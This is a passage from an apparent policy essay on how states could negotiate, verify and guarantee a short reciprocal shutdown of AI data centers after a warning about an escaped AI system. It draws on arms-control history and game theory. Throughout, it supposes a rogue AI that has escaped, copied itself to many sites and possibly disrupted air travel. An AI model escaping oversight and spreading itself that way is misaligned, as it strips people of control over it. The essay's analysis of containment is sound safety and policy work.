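2. Neither will hold back unless it can see that the other is doing the same, since a rival that armed in secret would gain the upper hand.
3. Monitoring that is good enough to catch a cheat also reveals other things, such as where the monitored state keeps its forces and how well it defends them.
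4. The other side can use that knowledge to threaten or attack.
5. A state will therefore refuse monitoring once the exposure would cost it more than the agreement is worth.

An agreement is therefore possible only if one side can tolerate at least as much monitoring as the other needs. Otherwise, both sides arm even though both would prefer not to. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' arming between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

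The third premise is the best one to challenge. If inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, assurance would no longer conflict with secrecy. Harack and colleagues add that the conflict would also disappear if the rival's spies already knew everything inspectors might see by accident.

Inspecting the requesting state can make a host more willing to suspend, but this gain can be lost if inspectors also expose the host's own secrets. The host that suspected planted evidence expected a benefit of 36 from suspending and a loss of 45, of which 30 came from a 0.3 chance that others would exploit the pause. If inspectors in the requesting state reduce that chance to 0.1, the host's expected loss falls to 15 + 0.1 × 100 = 25, and it agrees to suspend. But if inspectors at its own sites expose secrets worth more than 11, the loss exceeds 36 and it refuses again.

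Inspection can't secure a suspension in every case. Before any joint finding, the host valued suspending at only 10, less than the direct cost of 15, so it would refuse even if inspectors could guarantee that nobody would exploit the pause.

### Managed access as a reply

Managed access is the standard way to weaken the third premise. Inspectors check one agreed fact, and the host may hide everything else. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets a state facing a challenge inspection remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers before inspectors enter. The state can also limit sample analysis to testing for the presence of particular chemicals. In nuclear arms control, host officials accompany foreign inspectors everywhere, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same in data centers.

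This approach suits a dark data center well. Harack and colleagues think an inspector using only human senses would be very unlikely to learn highly sensitive information there, because the building, the hardware and its connections are mostly what the inspector came to check. Chatham House's objection that China cannot let outsiders see confidential weights and training processes doesn't apply to an inspector reading a power meter. The host could even cover the racks, since the inspector could still measure the electricity going into them.

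Managed access works less well at a military site, where the location or even the existence of the machines may be secret. The MIRI draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive facilities, though Scher and colleagues admit that other states might find this unfair. Managed access also works badly in a search for undeclared chips, because a host allowed to cover part of a room can hide what the inspectors want to see, and they will have trouble telling a legitimate secret from a violation.

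The inspectors' equipment is another risk, because a tap that checks whether data is leaving a building could also copy the data. Baker and colleagues recommend simple devices with published designs. The host could scan the devices and take apart a random sample, but this would take time. During a full shutdown, no data should be moving, so the host can more quickly unplug the cable and let everyone see that it is disconnected.

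### UNSCOM and the limits of a UN flag

A state that distrusts inspectors may obstruct them, as Iraq did with the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM). The Security Council created UNSCOM in 1991, after the Gulf War, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it many of its experts. Harack and colleagues cite research that explains Saddam Hussein's obstruction partly by his fear that inspectors would expose the security apparatus that kept him in power.

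He had good reason to be afraid. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post that US intelligence had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's teams for three years without telling the commission. The equipment, hidden in towers that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, picked up Iraqi military communications. American and British forces had already bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, and their targets included Saddam's guards and security services. UNSCOM's inspectors, who had left just before the bombing, never returned.

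UNSCOM was neither disinterested nor discreet, and Iraq had accepted it only because it had lost a war. Its monitoring system was also used to eavesdrop, as the third and fourth premises of Coe and Vaynman's argument would predict. For AI, the obvious precaution is to have cameras store their pictures on site, where both sides can check them, with no transmitter that someone could use for another purpose.

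However, inspectors who are cut off from intelligence services may not know where to look. UNSCOM needed outside information because the government it was inspecting was deceiving it. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA has also relied on intelligence from its members, for instance about undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea. Their draft treaty would give the United States and China everything that its technical body receives or generates, so the inspected state would have to trust each inspector to leave irrelevant secrets out of the report.

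Iraq also shows how hard it is to prove that nothing is hidden. American search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. Years of inspections had not convinced Washington that there were none, partly because Iraq had destroyed some weapons in secret and kept poor records of their destruction. A host that hurriedly deletes a rogue model without witnesses could have the same trouble proving that the model is gone.

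### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection lets one state demand a short-notice visit to a site that another state has not declared or may have lied about. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member this right. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and the convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state has up to 108 hours from the team's arrival to let the team inside the site.

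No challenge inspection is known to have taken place since the convention came into force. Members have run practice exercises, but they have settled real suspicions in other ways. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, Britain asked the convention's inspectorate to confirm what the poison was, but did not demand an inspection in Russia. Demanding an inspection is a considerable risk for the accuser. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the evidence is already gone, the accused can claim innocence and demand an inspection in return. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but there is little evidence either way because nobody has used the power.

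The MIRI draft has a faster version, in which the accused state must open the site within 24 hours after the Executive Council calls for an inspection. During those hours, other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. The technical body would choose inspectors from lists kept for the purpose, and both the accuser and the accused must approve them. No state has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

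However, the 24 hours begin only after the council has agreed, and it decides by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Inspections under the chemical convention are slower but much harder to block, since they go ahead unless a large majority objects. For an AI emergency, combining the convention's voting rule with MIRI's deadline would be better than either system alone. The limit of 20 visits may be ample for policing a long-term ban, but it would need reconsidering for an emergency, since inspecting a system that had spread to dozens of small sites could use it up in a day.

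### The Black Sea inspections

The Black Sea Grain Initiative shows that enemies can inspect ships together during a war. In July 2022 Russia and Ukraine signed separate but matching agreements with Turkey and the United Nations to let ships carry Ukrainian grain past the Russian navy. Russia wanted proof that the ships would not bring back weapons, so teams with Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN members searched the ships near Istanbul on the way in and out. The arrangement lasted almost a year and moved about 33 million tonnes of food.

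These teams were not disinterested, but each side could trust the result because its own people took part in the inspections. The teams also had little need for discretion, because they searched commercial ships in Turkish waters and never had to enter Russian or Ukrainian territory. AI inspections would require the host to accept more, because inspectors would have to go inside its data centers.

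The arrangement depended on Russia's continued consent. When Russia suspended its participation for a few days in the fall of 2022, the UN and Turkey carried on inspecting without it. When it withdrew in July 2023, the initiative ended. Inspections had already slowed from about ten a day in October 2022 to about five the following spring, as ships queued off Istanbul. Ukraine accused the Russian inspectors of stalling, which Russia denied. A host might fear similar delays if a mixed team had to approve the restart of its data centers, since a rival's inspector could keep them closed by working slowly. The host could insist that approval take effect automatically after a fixed time unless the team reports a specific problem.

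### Who could serve, and how soon

No body of AI inspectors is ready to deploy. The IAEA is the closest model, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of its methods for lessons that might apply to AI. IAEA staff know how to seal doors and protect confidential information, but they would need help from data center engineers. National AI safety institutes could lend staff, though a Chinese host would hardly consider British or American officials neutral. The United Nations is at an earlier stage. Its Scientific Advisory Board has produced a brief on verifying claims about advanced AI without undermining confidentiality, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*.

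Baker and colleagues argue that an outside body is easier to trust than a national verification office, but takes longer to set up and lacks a major power's intelligence services. As a compromise, they suggest that a national office hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. These hires could also make site visits. For a simple check that machines are off, speed and acceptance probably matter more than deep knowledge of AI, so electricians and network engineers could do most of the work. If no outsider is acceptable to both sides, mixed teams on the Black Sea model could carry out the inspections.

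A small incident would require a manageable number of inspectors. If the three countries have four affected sites each, and two inspectors watch each site in each of three daily shifts, the job takes 12 × 2 × 3 = 72 people, plus relief staff and a few specialists to count chips. Harack and colleagues warn that repeatedly inspecting all of the world's millions of AI chips would be infeasible, so no such force could keep watch over a system that had spread widely.

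Speed is a bigger problem. On the chemical convention's timetable, up to five days could pass between the notice and the inspectors' entry, more than a third of a two-week suspension. The first Black Sea inspection took place 12 days after the signing. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors be able to reach any sizable group of chips within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, but they must first get to that airport, and a rogue AI may have disrupted air travel. The host would probably have to shut down before anyone could check. In the meantime, it could put its own seals on the breakers, film the process and save the electricity company's records for the inspectors.

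## Reciprocal suspension

In a reciprocal suspension, the requesting state also halts comparable systems of its own, including ones the danger has not reached, so that it doesn't gain an advantage from the host's suspension. Neutral inspectors could show the host that the affected data centers in the other two countries are off, but the requesting state may have dozens of others where companies would otherwise keep training their next models while the host's machines sit idle.

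The two halts don't have to match perfectly. The host that suspected planted evidence was only $9 billion short of agreeing. A reciprocal halt would persuade it by cutting its expected loss from others exploiting the pause by $10 billion, from $30 billion to $20 billion.

### When matching is enough

A promise to match works only if each side would want to halt once it was sure the other had halted. The payoffs below come from *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020). Each cell lists the requesting state's payoff first and the host's second.

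If each side prefers a joint halt to advancing alone:

| | Host halts | Host continues |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting state halts | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Requesting state continues | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each side prefers to advance alone:

| | Host halts | Host continues |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting state halts | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Requesting state continues | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

With the first set of payoffs, a host that expects the requesting state to halt gets 2 by halting and 1 by continuing, so it halts. The same is true for the requesting state, so neither has to be threatened with punishment. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. The suspension can still fail, because a state that expects the other to continue does better by continuing too. With these payoffs, a state should halt if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to halt.

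The second set of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. By continuing, a state gets 2 instead of 1 if the other side halts, and 0 instead of −1 if the other side continues. Both therefore continue and get 0, when they could have had 1. Promising to halt if the other side does doesn't help, since each side would gain by breaking the promise. A penalty worth more than 1 for continuing would make both sides halt, but somebody has to be able to impose it. The result is no better if only one side prefers advancing alone to a mutual halt, because that side continues whatever the other does, so the other continues too.

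Researchers disagree about which game describes the AI race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. In its example, the US government considers losing control of a superintelligence as bad as China gaining a decisive military advantage. Much of the argument depends on this premise, which a government that feared China more than AI would reject. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that they sabotage each other. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that threaten both countries.

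These models describe races that last for years. A state that advances alone for only two weeks gains less, and if the warning is true, it also keeps a runaway system on its territory. Both points make an emergency more like a stag hunt. However, a host that puts the danger at 5% may mainly see a chance to gain two weeks on its rivals, so it might need a joint team's finding before an offer to match its suspension has any effect.

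### Who stops first

The two sides could halt their systems at the same hour. Neither would be exposed for long, but they would first have to agree on the time and on which systems to halt.

The two states could also suspend their systems in steps. If each halts a tenth of its systems and then waits for the other to do the same, a state that gets cheated at the first step has given up only a tenth. But an escaped system could use the waiting time to copy itself, so the state hosting it would have to shut down the affected machines at once. To keep the exchange fair, the requesting state would then have to make its largest cut first.

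In a requester-first suspension, the requesting state halts its own systems, invites the host to follow by a deadline, and restarts if the host doesn't. This is the fastest version because it needs no negotiation. With a 48-hour deadline, the requesting state risks about two days of progress.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes something similar on a much larger scale. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

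The idea of going first dates from the Cold War. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed reducing tension through "graduated and reciprocated" steps, a strategy known as GRIT. One side makes a small concession without waiting for a deal, and makes larger ones if the other side responds. According to the rules quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), the side going first should announce each step publicly beforehand and invite the other to reciprocate. It should also keep going for a considerable time even if the other side doesn't respond, which would be difficult in a two-week emergency.

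President Kennedy tried something like reciprocal suspension in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later, Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, and within ten days of Kennedy's announcement the two sides had agreed on a hotline. By autumn the exchange was stalling. West Germany objected, an election year was approaching, and the Soviet government had begun making offers of its own that Washington felt pressure to match.

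Kennedy may not have been following Osgood. His national security adviser said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later, although Sarah Bidgood of the James Martin Center notes that Kennedy's papers list Osgood's book. She also cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's warning that trust built on small steps may not survive larger ones, since the temptation to cheat grows with the stakes.

### What a halt reveals

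Suspending first can also help the host judge whether the warning is sincere. A state that invented an emergency to overtake the host would defeat its purpose by halting its own laboratories, while a state that believes its warning gives up much less by halting them. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other this way if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

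Suppose, for illustration, that a sincere state would back up its dossier with a halt 80% of the time, and a bluffing state 10% of the time. The dossier alone had a likelihood ratio of 2. Together, the dossier and the halt have a ratio of 16, which raises the host's credence from 5% to about 46%, nearly as high as a joint technical team's finding would raise it.

But a state that is well ahead can halt briefly and still keep its lead, so a short halt proves little. In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", put the US lead over China at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Two weeks is only 5 to 8% of that lead. Companies have managed short halts too. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after incidents in July 2026, then largely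 restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards.

A leading state could announce a halt that sounds impressive but gives up almost nothing. Lifland estimates that postponing a pretraining run (the main, most expensive stage of training) by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

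If a bluffing state would match the suspension half the time, the likelihood ratio drops to 3.2 and the host's credence to 14%. Suspending is then worth only 29 to the host, against a cost of 45. The host could still agree, because a matching halt limits what a bluffing state can gain. It would do so if the halt and its inspectors brought its cost down to 25, as in the inspection example. This wouldn't work against a state that raised a false alarm for another reason, such as getting its experts close to the host's model weights.

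Kydd later looked for a halt that would be meaningful without being too risky to make. In the version Yoder and Haynes describe, two states choose twice whether to cooperate, and the first choice matters less than the second. A dishonest state might halt in the first round to fool the other in the second. The first round therefore has to matter enough to make that bluff not worthwhile, but not so much that an honest state is afraid to halt.

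With the payoffs above and a 20% chance that the other side is honest, the stakes of the first round must be between 40% and 67% of those of the second. If the stakes grow with the length of the halt, this means a trial of roughly six to nine days before the full two weeks, which is too slow for most emergencies. If the chance of honesty is only 5%, the range shrinks to between 10% and 11%. A suitable first step always exists in theory, but governments that deeply distrust each other would be unlikely to find it in so narrow a range.

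The experimental evidence is also less encouraging than the theory. When Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory, medium-sized stakes helped honest players cooperate most, as Kydd predicted, but the effect was much smaller than expected and low initial trust did more damage. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) similarly reports that in 43 exercises where players acted as governments and AI companies, trust was difficult and deception was common even after players agreed to slow down. These findings are based on the recollections of the three people who ran the games rather than on counts of how often each agreement failed.

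### What counts as comparable

A fair matching suspension is hard to define when one state has far more compute than the other. Suppose the requesting state has 1,000,000 AI chips and the host has 100,000. The host must close sites with 50,000 chips, which run all its most capable models. The requesting state uses 400,000 chips for equally capable models, and the escaped system has reached one of the requesting state's own sites, which has 20,000 chips. The table shows what the requesting state would halt under four measures of a fair match, and how its tenfold advantage would change during the suspension.

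| Measure | Chips the requesting state halts | Share of its chips | Its advantage in running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chips | 50,000 | 5% | 19 to 1 |
| Equal share | 500,000 | 50% | 10 to 1 |
| Equal capability: both halt all models as capable as the escaped one | 400,000 | 40% | 12 to 1 |
| Equal duration: both close affected sites for 14 days | 20,000 | 2% | about 20 to 1 |

Suspending equal numbers of chips or suspending for equal durations would roughly double the requesting state's advantage, even though both sound fair. Suspending an equal share of chips would preserve the existing advantage, but the requesting state would have to switch off ten times as many chips as the host. Its companies might reasonably ask why they should shut down half their machines because of an accident abroad.

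A suspension based on equal capability would address the danger most directly, but the two sides would have to agree on how to measure capability. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses training compute as a stand-in. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Engineers can estimate this compute without seeing a model's weights. However, better training methods keep producing more capable models from the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold could soon exempt a dangerous model. A limit on new training also wouldn't stop the use of models that are already trained.

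The requesting state could address the host's fear of falling behind by halting its own research and training while still serving its customers, instead of matching the host's shutdown exactly. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, suggests enforcing a temporary pause by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference. Keeping services running would spare the requesting state's public most of the disruption, but the host's customers would still be without service.

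Any measure also affects who will be ahead afterwards. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would reject a long slowdown that let China catch up, while Beijing would view a slowdown as containment if it preserved a decisive American lead. A two-week suspension would change the balance much less, so the states might accept a rough match if they agreed that it set no precedent.

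### What has to stay on

Neither side could switch off everything. Hospitals may use AI to read scans, and grid operators may use it to balance supply and demand. Defenders may also need their best AI models to find the escaped system and repair the flaws it exploited. If those models ran in an affected data center, the host would have to move them to clean machines without also moving the escaped system.

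Exemptions can become loopholes because inspectors would struggle to tell whether the exempt chips were doing only essential work. If both states in the example exempted 20% of their chips as essential, the requesting state would keep 200,000 running, twice as many as the host owns. Cyberdefense is the hardest case because a model that can find flaws in a network can also be used to attack one, and the agencies that run cyberdefense would be least willing to let inspectors watch.

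An inference exemption has a similar weakness. AI models now do some of the work of AI research, so a company could keep improving its next model while claiming to serve users. The states could reduce this risk by exempting named services instead of whole industries, limiting the chips for each service, and banning training on those chips. They would need inspectors to check that companies followed these rules.

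Kennedy's halt led to a treaty in August 1963 that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Exempting underground tests made the treaty possible because the two sides could not agree on inspections for them. But both kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

### The test moratoria

An earlier halt to nuclear testing shows that matching restraint can hold for a while without a treaty. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from October 31, when talks on a ban were due to open, if the Soviet Union did the same. Both sides rushed to finish their tests before that date. The Soviet Union set off two more in early November, then the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped for almost three years.

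The halt was easy for them at first, since their laboratories had just collected a great deal of data. But no treaty bound them to it, and the talks stalled over inspection. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the halt, tested its first bomb in February 1960. By the summer of 1961 the superpowers were in a crisis over Berlin, and the Soviet Union had secretly prepared a new series of tests. It began them on September 1 and carried out more than 50 in about two months.

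The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but was not ready to start a new atmospheric series until April 1962. Kennedy concluded that the country should never again accept a moratorium without inspection. The Soviet Union had used the halt to prepare, and the American laboratories had lost some of their readiness. A two-week AI halt leaves less time to prepare or to lose readiness, but companies might rush to finish training runs before it began.

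The Soviet moratorium of 1985 failed because the United States did not join it. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

The Reagan administration replied that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests and would lose little by stopping, and that nobody could verify a ban. The administration also wanted to keep testing for its own weapons programs, whatever the Soviet Union did. Gorbachev gave up a fair amount by halting tests for 18 months, which was evidence of his sincerity, but sincerity alone couldn't persuade a government that preferred to continue testing.

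Gorbachev had more success when he made concessions Washington wanted. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes his willingness to give up some of the Soviet military's most advanced systems, especially the Oka missile. In December 1987, the two governments signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles.

### The 1991 initiatives

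The presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991 are the most encouraging case. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, American officials worried that the Soviet government might lose control of its thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. On September 27, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range weapons worldwide and remove others from its ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. Bidgood counts Bush's approach as an example of Osgood's method.

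Like a state requesting an AI suspension, Bush wanted another government to secure dangerous systems on its own territory, and he offered to give up comparable ones. The offer worked quickly because both sides already had good reasons to get rid of these weapons. American short-range missiles in Europe had lost most of their purpose when the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, dissolved, so Bush would have lost little if Gorbachev had refused. A government that offered to suspend a domestic AI company's newest models would give up something far more valuable than obsolete artillery shells.

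Neither side inspected the other's withdrawals, and American officials later doubted that Russia had finished its share. Gorbachev's reply also included another one-year halt to nuclear tests. This time the United States followed within about a year, after Congress voted for a moratorium. The Cold War was over, and Congress saw less need for new warheads.

### Positions on an AI pause

Support for a coordinated slowdown grew quickly in 2026. By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk going first.

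Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has tried to find a middle position. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress, with coordination between democracies and authoritarian governments where possible. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that on December 6 he opposed a unilateral US pause but said a global one that included China was worth attempting, although he thought the chances of China joining were "very low".

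The AI Futures Project's Plan A is one of the more detailed proposals for a mutual pause from outside the AI companies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) says that under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would regulate its own companies. The paper argues that such restraint works only if each side can react in time to a secret advance. Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of the relevant compute sits in large data centers that states could declare.

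The US government has resisted an AI slowdown. Two days after Amodei and other company leaders called for one in September, Trump replied that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also called for leaving AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). Garekar (2026) judged that major safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident (*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

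A two-week halt after such an incident would be a much smaller request than a general slowdown. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in a September interview that worried companies could simply stop on their own, but also that talks with China should focus on avoiding shared risks. According to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, Trump had just announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response to runaway AI. A government could refuse to slow development and still agree to match an emergency halt, but neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly promised to match one.

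## Guarantees against exploiting the pause

A matching halt stops the requesting state from getting ahead with its own AI models, but its cloud companies could still sign up the host's customers, and its spies could still try to steal the host's secrets. Guarantees are commitments not to exploit the pause in these or similar ways, backed if possible by a penalty for breaking them. The table divides the host's expected $30 billion loss in the worked example among five kinds of exploitation, using illustrative proportions, and matches each with a guarantee.

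| Form of exploitation | Guarantee | Sign of a breach | Expected loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret advance (developing AI covertly while others have stopped) | Development standstill | Unexplained power use; a surprisingly good model soon afterwards | 12 |
| Taking the host's customers | Freeze on customer switching | New long-term contracts | 7 |
| Theft or sabotage while outsiders have access | Limits on access | Copied drives; altered software | 5 |
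| Military pressure | Non-aggression pledge | Troop movements; cyberattacks | 3 |
| Refusing to let the suspension end | Expiry date with snapback | Repeated demands for extensions | 3 |

A standstill that halved the host's expected loss from a secret advance would save it $6 billion. A customer freeze that prevented most switching might save another $4 billion. Together they would more than cover the $9 billion shortfall of the host that suspected planted evidence.

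A development standstill could include more countries and companies than a matching halt, because those with no affected machines could also join. They would promise not to start new training runs until the host is back online, but could keep their existing services running.

A customer freeze can't forbid all switching between providers, because a hospital whose cloud provider has closed needs another one that day. The requesting state could instead allow only temporary contracts that end when the host's data centers reopen. It can enforce this rule on its own companies, but not on a provider in a country outside the agreement.

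Limits on access matter most if joint teams or inspectors have entered the host's buildings. Someone who can reach an idle server may be able to copy its drives or alter its software, so the host would want to check the machines before restarting them. A non-aggression pledge would have to cover cyberattacks as well as attacks by troops, since the host may have switched off models that defend its networks.

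An expiry date lets the host resume all suspended activity on a set day without anyone's permission. Snapback is a right, agreed in advance, to resume suspended activity or restore penalties if the other side breaks the terms.

### The commitment problem

All these guarantees are promises about what a state will do after the host has shut down and lost much of its bargaining power. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why such promises can fail even between governments that understand each other perfectly. They face a commitment problem when both want a deal, but one will later gain by breaking it and can't credibly promise not to.

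Fearon's simplest example has two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because whoever gets shot can't retaliate.

In a second example, one state is growing stronger. It would like to promise its weaker neighbor that it won't demand more later, but once it is stronger it will have every reason to do so. The neighbor may therefore fight now, while its chances are better. In Fearon's model, it attacks if

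δ·p₂ − p₁ > c·(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war now, p₂ is its chance in the next period, c is what a war would cost the declining state, and δ (between 0 and 1) is how much the states value the next period compared with this one. Suppose δ is 0.9, the rising state's chance is now 50%, and a war would cost the declining state twice what is at stake in a single period. The declining state will attack if it expects the rising state's chance to exceed about 58% in the next period. Even if it doesn't fear an invasion, it would attack to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later.

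Fearon applies similar reasoning to Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defense of Leningrad. The Finns believed he would use them to press for more, and their refusal led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid.

A host state that refuses to suspend is in much the same position as Finland, although refusing is far less drastic than going to war. It may believe that the requesting state means well today and still expect that state to use any lead it gains. Powell (2006) finds that the different commitment problems Fearon describes share the same basic mechanism, in which power shifts and the state that gains can't bind itself. A two-week halt is easier to agree on than a permanent concession because it should shift power less and the host gets its machines back.

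Fearon also points to a remedy in which the side that is gaining gives away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this by letting rivals take territory to match their own gains. In an AI suspension, the requesting state could publish any research its laboratories did during the halt, so that the host shared the benefit.

### The assurance dilemma

Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, argues that the target of a threat gives in only if it believes that doing so will spare it from punishment. But whatever makes the threat more convincing, such as moving troops or drafting sanctions, also makes that harder to believe. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma.

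*When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's 2025 book *The Art of Coercion*, cites counts in which American threats succeeded only 18 to 31% of the time. Pauly gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies. The threatening state may have other complaints, as when South Africa's apartheid government expected sanctions over its racial policies to continue whatever it did about nuclear weapons. Another country may punish the target for its own reasons. Complying may also reveal misdeeds that lead to new demands.

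Pauly's remedies apply fairly directly to an AI emergency. The requesting state can separate the suspension from its other disputes with the host, such as those over chip exports. It can get its allies and its own legislature to support the terms before making the offer. If it already knows the escaped model is running on smuggled chips, it can say so and promise not to punish the host for them. The host then has less to fear from letting a joint team inspect its machines.

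Britain and the United States used some of these methods with Libya, which agreed in December 2003 to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. Muammar Qaddafi suspected they would disarm him and then attack. According to Pauly, the invasion of Iraq that year made him demand more assurance instead of simply frightening him into compliance. The two governments kept potential spoilers out of the talks. They also showed Libya intelligence from the smuggling network that had supplied it, so Qaddafi could see how much they already knew.

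In March 2011, Britain, the United States and other countries began bombing Qaddafi's forces during an uprising. He was overthrown and killed that year. Pauly regards this as reneging on the bargain. The governments could reply that they were enforcing a UN resolution to protect civilians, in a crisis nobody had foreseen in 2003. North Korea's government described Libya's disarmament as a trick that had prepared the way for an attack. Iran still signed a nuclear deal in 2015, so Libya's fate did not make such assurances worthless everywhere.

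### What can back a promise

A deposit gives the requesting state something to lose. Suppose it could gain $10 billion by breaking a promise and has a 50% chance of getting caught. With a deposit of more than $20 billion, the expected loss from cheating would exceed the gain, since 0.5 × 20 = 10. The money could sit in escrow, but somebody has to decide whether a breach occurred, which may take months, so the deposit should stay locked until auditors have checked the records. No realistic deposit would deter a government that expected a decisive lead over its rivals, so deposits suit smaller temptations, such as poaching customers.

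Third-party guarantors could punish a breach, but only if they are able and willing to confront the state that commits it. Ukraine's experience shows how little a guarantor may promise. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory. It agreed to send them to Russia, and in December 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force or economic coercion against it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. The promises are called "assurances" in the English text, and the American negotiators had deliberately avoided any commitment to defend Ukraine.

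Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Britain and the United States responded with sanctions and later supplied weapons, but did not send troops to fight. It's unclear whether keeping the Soviet warheads would have protected Ukraine, because Moscow controlled the launch codes. The Budapest Memorandum still shows the weakness of a guarantee that names no penalty and leaves each guarantor free to decide what to do.

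Ukraine needed the promises to last indefinitely because it had given up its weapons for good. A host that suspends for two weeks needs most guarantees to last only a little longer than that. Guarantees that protect secrets are the exception, because if a rival copies the host's model weights during the pause, the host can't regain its advantage by restarting. The host should therefore insist on its strictest terms for access.

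Automatic expiry depends much less on outsiders. If the agreement ends on day 14 unless the host renews it, the host can turn its machines back on without anyone having to find a breach or punish a powerful state. For this to work, the host must keep physical control of the machines, with no foreign seal or switch that could prevent a restart.

The host may also need the power to restart early if the requesting state cheats. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal shows both the use and the limits of such a power. Iran shipped out about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium and put roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage in exchange for sanctions relief. The other parties got an unusually strong snapback clause. Any one of them could start a 30-day countdown to the return of UN sanctions, and the Security Council could stop it only with a resolution that any permanent member could veto.

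Iran had no comparable way to penalize the United States. In May 2018 Donald Trump withdrew from the deal and began restoring American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within its limits. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed those limits step by step. Because it had kept its centrifuges and its experts, it could rebuild its program, but rebuilding did not bring back the sanctions relief it had lost. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and Britain, France and Germany used the snapback to restore UN sanctions.

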